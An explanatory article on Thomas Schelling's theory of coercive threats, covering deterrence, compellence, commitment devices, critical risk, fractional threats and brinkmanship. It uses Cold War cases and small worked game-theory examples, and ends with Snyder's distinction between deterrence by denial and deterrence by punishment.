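# Coercive threats and why they succeed only when they are not carried out

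## What a coercive threat is and why carrying it out means it has failed

A coercive threat is an attempt to change what someone chooses by making harm depend on the choice. Examples include a kidnapper's ransom demand, a union's strike notice, and a government's announcement that it will retaliate if another state invades its ally. The party making the threat is called the coercer, and the party facing it is called the target. The coercer makes a demand, threatens harm if the target refuses, and gives an assurance, often unspoken, that a target who complies will escape the harm. Coercion succeeds when the target, after weighing the threat and the assurance, chooses what the coercer wanted.

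Most of the theory goes back to Thomas Schelling, an American economist who shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics. He worked on it during the nuclear arms race of the 1950s and 1960s, but his examples also included trade unions, gangsters, drivers at a junction and his own children. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described a theory of deterrence as a theory of the skilful non-use of military forces, and remarked that a successful strike by workers may even be one that never takes place.

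If the target of a coercive threat gives in, the coercer has what it wanted and no reason to do the harm. If the coercer does the harm, the target has already refused, so the threat has failed to make it comply. Carrying out the threat usually hurts the coercer too. For example, strikers lose wages, and a state that retaliates loses soldiers.

### Brute force and coercion

People can also get what they want by force without threatening anyone. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, calls this brute force. An army that overruns a province takes it directly and needs no decision from the people who held it. It only has to be stronger than the defender. Force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, but coercion needs a victim who can suffer or has something to lose, because inflicting pain helps the coercer only through what the victim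 does to avoid it.

Brute force can therefore accomplish only what requires no help from the other side. A police officer who stuns a man with a blow cannot make him walk to jail, but a hold that hurts only while he resists can. Signing a treaty, paying a ransom and revealing where the money is all require the other side to act, so coercion can bring them about but brute force cannot.

The same act can be brute force or coercion, depending on its purpose. Schelling's example is the American campaigns against the Comanches. Hunting them down to exterminate them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion, though the suffering might have looked much the same. Prison can also serve either purpose. When the authorities lock people up to keep them from causing trouble, they measure success by how many are behind bars, but when they use prison as a threat, they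 measure it by how few they have to put there.

Whether an attack is closer to a threat or to brute force also depends on whose decision one is considering. German bombs were pure violence to Londoners in 1940. A few casualties were not going to force any decision on Churchill's government, which worried about the bombs because frightened people came late to work or stayed at home. For the government, the raids were closer to brute force than to a threat because they drained its strength.

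In *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, Tami Davis Biddle concludes that coercion leaves the outcome in the enemy's hands and needs his cooperation, however unwilling. Military officers tend to like this implication of the theory least. Biddle reports that a draft of American joint doctrine, unpublished when she wrote, used "compellence" (Schelling's word for one form of coercion) to mean brute force. The misuse matters because a planner who forgets that the target has a choice will overrate material superiority. Even a much weaker target can still decide to bear the pain.

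Schelling set three conditions for coercion to be possible. The target has to anticipate the harm, so unexpected harm cannot coerce. The target also has to be able to avoid the harm by complying; the prospect of certain death gives a person no choice to make. Finally, the two sides' interests cannot be wholly opposed, because a coercer that wanted the target's pain above all would simply inflict it. Coercion is possible when the coercer values what the target could do for it much more than hurting the target, and the target would rather comply than be hurt. The coercer therefore has to know something about what the target treasures and fears, which a conqueror relying on strength can largely ignore.

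Hostage-taking is the purest case of a coercive threat. The captor's leverage comes entirely from harm he has not yet done. Biddle points out that killing the hostage leaves the other side with no reason to concede.

Harm already done can still help a coercer if it makes the threat of further harm more believable. In 1847 an American army under General Scott besieged Vera Cruz. After forty-eight hours of shelling, the foreign consuls asked Scott for a truce so that women, children and neutrals could leave. He refused, counting on their presence to hasten the surrender. The army later took Mexico City with little brutality and traded it for what the United States wanted from the war. Schelling thought the Mexican government had learned what was at stake from the siege of Vera Cruz, which was evidence of what might come next.

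### Threats, warnings and promises

Schelling uses "threat" more narrowly than it is used in ordinary speech, where it covers almost any announcement of unpleasant consequences. In his sense, someone makes a threat by saying he will do something if the target refuses, when he would plainly prefer not to do it once the target had refused. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will shoot is making a threat. If he says he will call the police, he is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. A firm that says it will match a rival's price cut is also only giving a warning if matching the cut would be its best response in any case.

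Warnings can fail too, since the speaker may have trouble proving what his incentives are. But he only has to reveal them, whereas someone making a threat has to persuade the target that he will act against his incentives or that he has changed them.

A promise offers the other party something it wants, usually in return for something. An exception is the witness to a crime, who has every reason to promise silence, unasked, to a criminal who would otherwise kill him. Every coercive threat includes a promise, the assurance that the threat won't be carried out if the target complies. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), that telling a man you will shoot if he takes another step deters him only if he also understands that you won't shoot if he stops.

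*The Strategy of Conflict* gives a numerical example of a threat that fails because the coercer hasn't promised restraint if the target complies. Left alone, the target gets a payoff of 5. The coercer threatens a response that would cut this to 1, but if the target gives way, the coercer's most profitable next step leaves the target with 0. The target can therefore believe the threat completely and still refuse, because 1 is better than 0. If the coercer can also promise to forgo that next step, which lowers its own payoff by 1, compliance brings the target 4 and the threat works. Governments that want spies or conspirators to reveal themselves face the same problem, because relentless pursuit won't induce them to come forward unless those who do so get immunity.

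Schelling admitted that he could not exactly distinguish threats from promises. He tried defining a promise as a commitment that the other party can enforce or release as it chooses, but noticed that the definition failed in some cases. He settled for treating threats and promises as aspects of one tactic.

A promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, because he then has to deliver the reward, whereas a threat burdens its maker when it fails. Someone who promises twice the necessary reward therefore gives up more than he needed to, but someone who threatens twice the necessary harm loses nothing if the target complies. Schelling gave the example of a person who would have settled for threatening with tear gas but has only a grenade. If the target does what he asks, he loses nothing by having made the larger threat.

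Schelling put limits on this, since bigger threats may cost more to equip and there is always some risk that the threat will fail and leave the coercer to face the consequences. A bigger threat can also be harder to believe. He thought that threatening atomic destruction for a small misdemeanour would be superfluous rather than expensive, unless the person threatened found it too awful to be real and ignored it.

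### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence is coercion meant to stop a target from starting something. Schelling proposed the word "compellence" for coercion meant to make a target do something, or stop what it is already doing, because he could find no suitable English word for it.

Much of the difference depends on who has to move first. Suppose I park my car across your road. Just by sitting there, I have threatened you with a collision, and you decide whether it happens. Making me leave is harder. You have to drive at me so fast that you cannot stop in time and only I can prevent the crash. If a car takes longer to start than to stop, you may not be able to do this.

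A deterrent harm is inflicted *if* the target acts, whereas a compellent harm often has to continue *until* the target acts, because starting it may be the only way for the coercer to become committed to it. The coercer then needs a form of pressure that it can tolerate for as long as the pressure takes to work. Threatening to throw a large bomb unless someone moves is a poor method because nobody believes the threat until the bomb is in the air, and by then the damage is done. Schelling found the same problem in the film of *A High Wind in Jamaica*, where a pirate captain puts a knife to a prisoner's throat to learn where the money is. The captain's mate laughs at him because the prisoner knows he can't tell them anything with his throat cut.

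Slower pressure avoids some of this difficulty. In June 1945, French forces that had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans announced that they would treat any effort to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman did not try to dislodge them. He notified de Gaulle that the French army, which depended entirely on American supplies, would receive no more until it withdrew from the Aosta Valley, and the French withdrew.

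A compellent demand also needs a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it has no need to. The demand must also have a clear limit, which deterrence usually has already. There was little doubt about what the Western garrison in Berlin was there to resist. Schelling contrasted it with a hypothetical Western move to relieve Budapest during the Hungarian crisis of 1956. If the Soviets had given way in the city, it would have been unclear whether the demand extended to the whole of Hungary or beyond.

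A target that cannot tell where the demands will end has less reason to meet the first one. In deterrence, the coercer can reassure the target with almost no effort, because each day that the target stays back and the coercer holds its fire is further evidence that compliance is safe. A target ordered to retreat a mile has no such record and may reasonably suspect that an order to retreat a second mile will follow. Assurance can fail in deterrence too, with worse results. If a state believes its enemy is about to attack whatever it does, the enemy's threat of retaliation gives it a reason to strike first.

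Deterrence and compellence overlap. A demand to stop an activity already under way, such as reconnaissance flights, has the timing problems of compellence even if it is worded as "don't". Conversely, President Kennedy's naval "quarantine" of Cuba in October 1962 had some of the passive quality of deterrence, because the ships were at sea and the Soviet government had about forty-eight hours to tell its steamers whether to seek a collision.

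### A threat in numbers

Schelling also reduced the basic situation to a small game, using letters for what each side loses if the coercer punishes. In the version below, the target's loss is 4 and the coercer's is 9. The target moves first. If it complies, the game ends. If it refuses, the coercer either relents or punishes.

| Outcome | Coercer's payoff | Target's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The target complies | 1 | 0 |
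| The target refuses and the coercer relents | 0 | 1 |
| The target refuses and the coercer punishes | −9 | −4 |

The assurance comes free in this version, since the coercer has no move left after the target complies.

The numbers in each column measure one player's preferences only. For each player, Schelling set the best outcome at 1 and the next best at 0, purely for convenience, so nobody can read off the table that punishment hurts the coercer more than the target. Nor would it matter much. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in their 1957 book *Games and Decisions*, had tied plausible threats to the idea that "this will hurt you more than it hurts me", and Schelling thought this was a mistake. Imagine a man who threatens to blow his brains out over your new suit unless you hand him the last slice of toast. What you do depends on whether you think he has arranged to have to go through with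 it, and comparing his injuries with yours won't settle that. (Schelling did give the comparison some weight where a threat might misfire.)

Game theorists solve this game by backward induction, which means reasoning from the last move to the first. If the target has refused, the coercer can relent, for a payoff of 0, or punish, for −9, so it relents. The target can work this out beforehand, so it chooses between complying, for 0, and refusing without being punished, for 1. It refuses, and the coercer ends up with 0, so the threat gained it nothing.

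Suppose the target were sure, for whatever reason, that refusal would bring punishment. It would comply, because complying gives it 0 and being punished gives it −4. The coercer would gain 1 without losing the 9 that punishing would take from it. A warning gets this result with no special effort. If the coercer's payoff from punishing were, say, 0.5, it would punish willingly, and the target would foresee this and comply.

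The bare threat passes an older test of rational play, the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is best against the others. Here the coercer's strategy is a plan for what to do if the target refuses. Leaving aside plans that involve chance, this game has two Nash equilibria. In one, the target refuses and the coercer plans to relent, and in the other, the target complies and the coercer plans to punish refusal. Given the plan to punish, the target does best to comply, and the coercer cannot improve on its payoff of 1 by changing a plan it never has to use. Successful coercion is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but it depends on a punishment the coercer would not actually carry out.

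The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), explained where the gap comes from: Nash's condition requires players to choose well only along the path that the game in fact takes. The German economist Reinhard Selten closed the gap in 1965 by requiring equilibrium in every subgame, which in a game like this one means in whatever remains to play from any point onward, including points that the players never reach. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every planned move would still be the mover's best when its turn came. The combination of compliance and a plan to punish fails this requirement, because once the target has refused, punishing is not the coercer's best move. Only refusing and relenting survives. (Selten went on to find faults in his own definition. His *Reexamination of the Perfectness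 Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) calls the earlier use of the word "perfect" premature and introduces a new concept. The threat game is simple enough not to need it.)

The Academy credits Schelling's work on commitments with inspiring Selten's refinement. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, agrees and suggests why earlier game theorists had tended to miss the problem. They followed John von Neumann in routinely reducing a game played over time to a single round in which everyone picks a complete plan at once. This leaves out the order of moves, and so the moment when the coercer would have to accept a loss to carry out the threat.

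People do carry out threats even when doing so badly hurts them. This is consistent with the argument, which takes the payoffs as given. The −9 has to cover everything the coercer cares about, including the pleasure of revenge and the effect on its reputation. If those outweigh the damage, then −9 was the wrong number, and the coercer was actually giving a warning. The argument does make some strong assumptions: the target knows the coercer's payoffs, neither side makes mistakes, and the payoffs include everything relevant that happens afterwards.

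The coercer's threat is worth something only if it is credible, meaning that the target believes the coercer would carry it out after a refusal. Under those assumptions, the target has good reason not to believe this. Myerson argues that if threats and promises are valuable only because they influence a choice, there is no general reason to expect anyone to want to honour them once the choice has been made. Schelling added that after a refusal both sides would be glad to see the threat undone, even if they disagreed about how. Yet before the target chooses, the coercer would gladly bind itself to punish, because the binding gets the result, and if it works the coercer never has to punish. To get its payoff of 1, the coercer has to change its own situation before the target moves, so that it either cannot relent or would lose more by relenting than by punishing.

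## How a threat is made believable, 1956 to 1966

A coercer can bind itself by putting up money. Suppose the coercer in the numerical game first deposits 10 with a third party, who keeps it if the coercer relents after a refusal. Relenting would then leave the coercer with −10, worse than the −9 it gets from punishing. The target foresees this and complies, and the coercer gets its deposit back. The deposit makes the plan to punish part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

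Schelling published this reasoning in 1956 in "An Essay on Bargaining", which became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. His example was a man haggling over a house worth $20,000 to him. The man makes an enforceable bet of $5,000 with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. At any higher price, the payment plus the lost bet would exceed what the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

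The seller can escape the bet by offering the third party a small sum to cancel it, pointing out that he will otherwise sell for $16,000 and the third party will get nothing. A forfeit therefore binds only if the third party is hard to reach or has reasons never to renegotiate. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, and most of the devices he collected are partial substitutes for one.

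Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture that the American economist had given in March 1959, listed four ways to make a threat plausible. The coercer can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what it would be rational for the coercer to do, or appear irrational. (Hitler, he added, managed this by being irrational.)

### Burning bridges and tripwires

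An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so an enemy that expected it to run has to plan for troops that can only fight. Schelling's modern example was Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese mainland that the Nationalist government on Taiwan still held. Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader, moved many of his best troops there, where evacuating under fire would have been very difficult. If the Communists attacked, those troops would have to fight, and the United States would probably have to help them.

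*National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014), a set of lecture notes on deterrence and compellence, stresses that the enemy has to see that the bridge is gone and that the army must have no means of rebuilding it. If the enemy doesn't notice, or is already too committed to its advance to stop, the army has to fight a battle that it could have avoided. At Quemoy, some of this risk fell on an ally, the American government, which found itself committed to an island that it might have preferred to see fall in 1949.

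Stationing troops in a threatened place can also make retreat very hard, though still possible. In the 1960s, about 7,000 American soldiers were stationed in West Berlin. They belonged to an Allied garrison of about 12,000, which could not have defeated the Soviet army around it. Schelling asked what these troops could do and answered, bluntly, that they could die. The American government might have given up a distant city, but it could hardly ignore the deaths of thousands of its soldiers. Strategists called such a force a tripwire. The journalist Walter Lippmann compared it to a jewellery shop's plate-glass window, which anyone can break, but not without causing an uproar.

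A tripwire deters only the moves that would set it off. The West had no clear obligation to defend the integrity of Berlin as a whole, and when the Wall went up in 1961, Western governments decided that their commitments did not require them to use force against it. Opponents can exploit such gaps with what Slantchev and others call salami tactics, a series of steps each too small to trigger the response. In his example, the Soviets send military advisers to East Germany, then tanks for training, then a division to keep order after some border incidents, and no one in the West is ever sure that an invasion has begun.

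If the Soviets had misread the tripwire and attacked the garrison, the losses would have had no obvious limit. Schelling noted that nobody had specified what the United States was committed to do next. It would presumably try to hold West Berlin, and to retake it if it fell, but at some point the war would no longer be about the city.

### Staking a reputation

Most commitments leave the coercer physically able to back down but weaken its position in later disputes if it does. In 1955, Congress passed the Formosa Resolution, which authorised the president to defend Taiwan, then usually called Formosa. Schelling read the resolution as a public ritual aimed mainly at the Chinese and Soviet governments. In his view, the United States was using it to create an obligation as well as to announce one, so that it could not back down without an intolerable loss of prestige.

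In the numerical game, a coercer will punish if it expects that relenting now would lose it more than 9 in future disputes. Slantchev writes that for this to happen, the coercer has to care enough about the future, its dealings with others have to continue for a long time, and its conduct in one dispute has to affect what they expect in the next. He considers all of these conditions hard to achieve. The commitment also needs publicity, so an opponent who can keep the negotiations secret can weaken it.

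A government that stakes its reputation on every issue will not be believed. Schelling thought that similar resolutions would lose their force if Congress passed one for every small territory it wanted the Soviets to leave alone. Opponents may also miss commitments that a government has never clearly announced. In early 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defence perimeter that left out South Korea, although he mentioned obligations through the United Nations. North Korea invaded in June, and the United States went to war. Schelling knew of no decisive evidence that the speech had influenced the decision to invade, but he thought that whoever made the decision had probably misjudged the American response. He also doubted that anyone could have confidently predicted that response in May.

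Later that year, China tried to warn that it would fight rather than let American forces occupy all of North Korea. The Americans either didn't receive the message, didn't understand it or didn't believe it, and they advanced with their forces badly exposed. China then entered the war. Its government had apparently been willing to carry out the threat all along, but this didn't deter the Americans because the warning had not convinced them.

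### Handing the decision to someone else

A coercer who would be tempted to relent can give the decision to an agent who would not. Schelling observed that a motorist settling a claim out of court can't threaten to sue as effectively as his insurance company. The company has to carry out such threats to protect its reputation for later cases, even when a lawsuit isn't worth its cost.

Governments can also make resistance more believable through standing orders to their armies. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order, to treat any order to stop as false, and to keep resisting even if the enemy threatened to bomb in retaliation. The Swiss army had given its soldiers a similar instruction in April 1940. Schelling supposed that both governments were mainly concerned with discipline and morale, but an invader who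 knew of the orders would have less hope of frightening a cabinet into surrender. A machine that retaliated automatically would take this further, because there would be nobody the invader could frighten into calling off the retaliation.

The drawback is that the government may not be able to reverse the decision after a misunderstanding. Slantchev imagines an American president who tells the Soviets that Congress won't ratify an agreement without further concessions. A leader used to totalitarian government may not believe that a legislature can constrain a president. If he doesn't, he holds out for terms the president has no power to grant, and the two sides miss an agreement they could have reached.

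### The last clear chance

In accident law, the doctrine of the "last clear chance" puts responsibility for a collision on the party that could still have avoided it when the other no longer could. Schelling drew a strategic lesson from this doctrine, which is that when both sides want to avoid a collision, the advantage often goes to the one that arranges things to its liking and leaves the other with the last chance to stop.

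When the Greek commander Xenophon faced an attack he had not sought, he placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine, so that only the enemy could withdraw. When he had to attack a hill, he left the defenders a way to escape. Slantchev points out that the Trojans in the *Iliad* got this wrong by repeatedly trying to burn the ships in which the Greeks could have gone home.

Slantchev also models the Cuban missile crisis as a simplified game in which both sides prefer war, with a payoff of −10 each, to leaving a direct military challenge unanswered, with a payoff of −15. If the United States attacks Cuba, the Soviets therefore fight back. If it imposes a blockade instead, the Soviets respect it, because doing so gives them −2, while running it leads to war and −10. Both sides are equally ready to fight whichever option the United States picks. The blockade works because the Soviets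 would have to take the step that starts the war.

Giving up the ability to stop helps only if the other side can still stop and knows that it is the only one that can. A driver who speeds up until he can't brake in time gains nothing if the other driver has done the same or isn't looking.

### Seeming not fully in control

A coercer may also persuade its target that it would carry out a threat even if doing so harmed the coercer. In Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives walks past the London police with nitroglycerin in his jacket and his hand on the detonator. He tells a companion that he is safe because the police believe he would use the explosive, not just because he carries it.

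Schelling's real example was Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, who told the American diplomat Averell Harriman in 1959 that any tanks sent to hold Berlin would burn and that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Khrushchev's colleagues at the table repeated "automatically". President Kennedy came close to threatening automatic retaliation in October 1962, when he promised a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union if anyone launched a nuclear missile from Cuba at a country in the Western hemisphere. His administration's policy was to respond in proportion to the provocation, but Schelling still found the threat somewhat believable because even a responsible government can't guarantee its own moderation after a nuclear explosion.

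He did not want the United States to depend on such performances. A government that has to appear responsible can't act impulsive forever, and he thought that $50 billion a year of defence spending ought to buy something better. The target may also see through the act. President Nixon wanted the Soviets and the North Vietnamese to think that he was out of control and might use nuclear weapons, but Slantchev judges that this did not work.

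Targets can benefit from seeming unreasonable too. In the early 1950s, British and American diplomats warned Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister, that he was doing his country irreparable harm in its dispute with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. He reportedly wore pyjamas and wept, and the diplomats apparently couldn't tell whether he had understood them. Schelling concluded that a threat won't work on someone who can't hear it, understand it or control himself, and that a coercer who realises this probably won't threaten him.

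### When the target has committed first

Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind a speaker absolutely. When two people bargain face to face there, the first to say the words wins. If they bargain by letter and the vow takes effect on signature, both may sign before either letter arrives. They are then bound to incompatible demands, and there is no deal.

A threat can also fail because the target has already bound itself to refuse. A coercer that then binds itself to punish only makes certain that both sides suffer. A target may commit early to make threats pointless. Schelling mentioned police forces whose officers carried numbered traffic tickets that they could not erase. An officer who wrote down the licence number before speaking to the driver made it useless for the driver to threaten him. Other targets make themselves hard to reach, since a racketeer can't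 demand protection money from someone who is never at home. But a target that does this after the coercer has committed itself is too late, and both sides lose.

Slantchev uses the July crisis of 1914 to show how such commitments can interact. Mobilisation followed railway timetables, and a country that halted it halfway would be vulnerable. Russia needed only a partial mobilisation to threaten Austria-Hungary, but it ordered a full one because it could not have switched from partial to full if Germany had attacked. Germany's plan for a war with Russia began with an attack on France and required German troops to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days. Governments that might have preferred to wait therefore had reason to act first.

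### Critical risk

A commitment to punish makes it possible for a threat to succeed, but it also makes failure worse for the coercer. In the numerical game, a coercer that is bound to punish gains 1 if the threat works and loses 9 if it fails. If it expects one refusal in ten, its average gain is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.

However, the target doesn't have to be certain that punishment will follow. Ellsberg described the coercer's problem as making the threat *sufficiently* plausible to the victim. In this game we can work out how plausible that is. Write π for the probability of punishment after a refusal. Complying gives the target 0. Refusing gives it 1 if the coercer relents and −4 if the coercer punishes, so on average it gets

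(1 − π) × 1 + π × (−4) = 1 − 5π.

The target's expected payoff from defiance falls below 0 once π is greater than 0.2. Writers on bargaining, who usually credit the idea to Ellsberg, call this threshold the critical risk, the probability of punishment above which the target does better to comply. If the target loses X when punished, the critical risk is 1/(1 + X), or 1/5 here. A harsher punishment lowers it. If the target stood to lose 99, a 1 per cent chance of punishment would make it indifferent between defying and complying.

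The formula depends on how the target values the outcomes and what it believes about the coercer, both of which the coercer can only estimate. Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art that requires more than logic, because these quantities are subjective.

### The fractional threat

Since the target will comply at any risk above 0.2, the coercer may not need to commit itself to punishing every refusal. Schelling worked out when it should instead make a fractional threat, which is a threat to carry out the harm with some probability below one. For example, the coercer might bind itself to spin a wheel if the target refuses, and to punish only if the wheel stops on red.

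Suppose there is a probability P that the threat will fail whatever its size. The message may not arrive, the target may have lost the ability to comply, or the coercer may be facing someone with quite different preferences. Let Y be the coercer's loss from punishing. As long as π is above the critical risk, the threat succeeds with probability 1 − P, and the coercer gets 1. With probability P it fails, and the coercer loses Y if the lottery comes out for punishment. On average, the coercer gets

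(1 − P) × 1 + P × π × (−Y) = 1 − P − PπY.

With P at 0.2 and Y at 9, this is 0.8 − 1.8π. The coercer gets 0 if it makes no threat, so the threat is worth making only if π is below 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. The workable range for π is therefore 0.2 to about 0.44.

| Probability of punishment after refusal (π) | Response of a target that can comply | Coercer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no threat) | Refuses | 0 |
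| 0.15 | Refuses | −1.35 |
| 0.21 | Complies | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | Complies | 0.35 |
| 0.44 | Complies | 0.01 |
| 1 (certain punishment) | Complies | −1.00 |

The coercer does best by threatening punishment with a probability just above 0.2. A lower probability is worse than no threat at all, because every target refuses and the coercer still risks having to punish. A threat of certain punishment can also make the target comply, but when it fails, as it does one time in five, carrying it out harms the coercer too much.

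With these payoffs, a threat of certain punishment is worth making only if the chance of failure is below 10 per cent. A lottery just above the critical risk can be worth making if that chance is no more than about 36 per cent. The advantage is smaller in an example of Slantchev's, where the defender should threaten certain war only if the chance of facing an undeterrable opponent is below 80 per cent, and a lottery raises that limit only to about 83 per cent. In Schelling's units, X and Y are both just 0.25 there, so only a large risk deters the opponent, and the defender gains little by avoiding punishment. Fractional threats help most when the punishment would be a disaster for both sides.

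The derivation depends on P staying the same when π changes. Schelling called this a somewhat special assumption and illustrated it with burglars. It holds if some burglars steal for money and stop when the risk of punishment reaches a critical level, while others steal for fun and would not stop for any available threat. If burglars instead vary by degrees in the risk they will accept, a higher probability of punishment deters more of them, and the coercer has a reason to set that probability above the minimum. The assumption suits a breakdown in communication better, since a threat that never arrives has no effect, however severe it is.

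He also noted that the lottery serves much the same purpose as a smaller punishment. A coercer who can reduce a fine or a prison term has little need for a lottery. It is useful when the only punishment available is too large and can't be divided.

### Punishment by accident

A threat can also be carried out by accident, before the target can comply or after it has complied. A householder's gun may fire by mistake, and a guard dog may bite someone who isn't trespassing. Schelling treated this separately from the risk that the target refuses. He assumed that the chance of an accident rises in proportion to π. For example, a dog that is more likely to bite burglars would also be more likely to bite the postman.

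If accidents are the only cause of failure and happen with probability *a*π, the coercer gets 1 without an accident and −Y with one, so its average payoff is 1 − *a*π(1 + Y). If *a* is 0.2 and Y is 9, certain punishment (π = 1) gives the coercer −1, because one threat in five is carried out by accident. Reducing π to 0.25 lowers the chance of an accident to 5 per cent and raises the payoff to 0.5. The target's critical risk is still 0.2, and the threat is worth making up to a π of 0.5.

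Sometimes a coercer can make a threat believable only by accepting some risk that the threatened disaster will happen. Schelling imagined a hitchhiker who pulls a gun on the driver. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and says he will kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker has no reason to believe the driver until the car speeds up, and from then on they may crash before he can throw the gun out. If every speed below sixty were safe and the car always left the road at sixty, the driver could not use this threat, because no speed would be dangerous without being fatal.

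### Threats that leave something to chance

A coercer who threatens a lottery still needs a commitment to hold it. After a refusal, the coercer loses 2.25 on average by holding a lottery with a 25 per cent chance of punishment, and loses nothing by cancelling it. The target can therefore expect the coercer to cancel unless something prevents it from doing so. Schelling then considered threats whose outcome the coercer could not fully control.

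In what Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance", the final outcome depends partly on things outside the coercer's control, such as a false alarm, a mechanical fault, the actions of a third party or somebody's panic. The coercer decides whether to enter a dangerous situation, but can't set the odds precisely or be sure of getting out. With a fractional threat, the coercer chooses the odds and a device such as a wheel produces the result. A government that only says "we may retaliate" makes neither kind of threat, because it admits that it will decide later, and the target can guess that it will then prefer to relent.

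Schelling's simplest example was a rowing boat. If I say that I'll tip us both into the water unless you row, you won't believe me. But if I rock the boat so that it might tip over, you have a reason to start rowing, even if you don't believe I would choose to drown. The danger has to be real, because merely telling you that the boat might tip over won't impress you.

Schelling thought that limited wars between great powers worked partly by raising the risk of general war. A small Western force that could not stop a Soviet advance could still make it dangerous by starting a fight that might spread. He compared the forces in Europe to a series of tripwires, each attached to a chance mechanism, with general war becoming more likely as the enemy crossed one after another. He therefore found the usual picture of a tripwire, which either sets off a general war or fails, too simple. He believed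 that the landing of American troops in Lebanon in 1958 had succeeded because it was risky.

This kind of threat also leaves a coercer better off if it has misjudged the target. If the enemy can't stop in time after a government threatens all-out war, the government must fight or lose its credibility. If it has threatened only a one-in-twenty chance of war, the odds are nineteen to one that it will avoid war. Avoiding war does not discredit the threat either, since someone who survives a round of Russian roulette has learned little about whether the next round is safe.

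The argument holds only if governments can stumble into a war that none of them wants. Schelling gave several reasons to think they can. They have to act on incomplete warnings that may be false. Both sides may take positions from which neither will retreat. Even a calm and orderly government can't predict exactly what it would do in a crisis, because its decision may depend on who is in the room, which studies its staff have finished, and what authority it has delegated.

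### Brinkmanship

Brinkmanship is the deliberate creation of a shared risk of disaster that the coercer does not completely control. Schelling described the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, and objected to the common image of a cliff edge where someone decides whether to jump. Two people stand on the slope, roped together, and neither knows exactly where he will slip. Either can put pressure on the other by moving down, but he puts himself in the same danger.

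Slantchev explains the difference with a modified game of chess. Suppose both players suffer a disaster worse than losing whenever one side's queen and the other side's knight have both crossed the middle of the board. The first player to cross is safe, because the other would have to cause the disaster deliberately. If instead a referee rolls a die on each turn while both pieces are across, and disaster follows only on a six, the second player can cross too. Both then wait for the other to retreat. If neither does, the chance of disaster within four rolls is about 52 per cent.

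The advantage goes to the player who commits first in the first version of the game, and to the one who can bear the danger longer in the second. A player who doubts his own nerve can still block his knight's retreat, so that only his opponent can end the danger. He can also bluff. Slantchev rejects the common claim that the side willing to run the greater risk always wins, because a less determined player can win if the other misjudges him. Later signalling models examine this uncertainty in detail.

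The obvious objection is that the risks sometimes come true. In the numerical game, a fractional threat with π at 0.25 and P at 0.2 ends in punishment 5 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a threat of certain punishment. The lottery is therefore an improvement for a coercer determined to make a threat. But if governments ran fourteen independent crises at a 5 per cent risk each, they would have a better than even chance of at least one disaster, and a single nuclear war would outweigh a long series of successes.

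People in a crisis may also fail to keep the risk at the level they intended. Slantchev warns that the opponent may be unable to back down, or may back down too late. McDermott, in an article on the psychology of nuclear brinkmanship, argues that emotions can bring chance into bargaining in ways that contradict the cost-benefit assumptions of deterrence theory. Schelling had allowed for panic and error as sources of risk, but his coercer still had to judge how much risk they added.

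Schelling recognised that governments could not make this kind of threat safer without weakening it. Reducing the danger to the coercer also reduces it for the target, and if the risk falls below the target's critical risk, the target has no reason to give way.

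## Denial and punishment as two ways to deter, 1959 to 1961

A defender can also deter an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, without threatening to hurt anyone afterwards. An invader who expects the defending army to stop him at the border has little reason to set out, even if his own cities are safe. In *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment*, a Princeton research monograph of January 1959, the American political scientist Glenn Snyder called this deterrence by denial. He called the threat to hurt the attacker in return deterrence by punishment. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), he tried to bring deterrence and defense into a single theory.

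A Kirkus review of Snyder's book summarized his explanation of why deterrence and defense had become separate subjects. The same weapons had once served equally well to deter an attack and to defend against it, but the long-range bomber and then nuclear weapons changed this. An army strong enough to discourage an invasion could usually help defeat one, whereas a bomber force can destroy the invader's cities without stopping his army. Governments therefore had to decide how much to spend on each purpose.

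### Snyder's distinction and Schelling's

A few years later, Schelling drew a related but different distinction in *The Diplomacy of Violence* between defence, which means fending off an assault, and deterrence, which means making someone afraid to attempt it. He classed defence with brute force and deterrence with the power to hurt. He observed that societies deal with criminals mainly through the power to hurt, since they punish people afterwards instead of surrounding everything with electric wires, masonry walls and armed guards.

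Snyder also separated deterrence from defence. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, quotes him as saying that deterrence works on the enemy's intentions, while defence reduces the enemy's capability to do damage. For example, a wall defends a house when it stops a burglar who tries to climb it. If the burglar sees the wall and goes home, it has deterred him by denial.

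| What the defender does | Snyder's term | Schelling's contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Stops an attack that is under way | Defence | Defence, a form of brute force |
| Discourages an attack by showing that it would probably fail | Deterrence by denial | No separate term |
| Discourages an attack by threatening to hurt the attacker | Deterrence by punishment | Deterrence, through the power to hurt |

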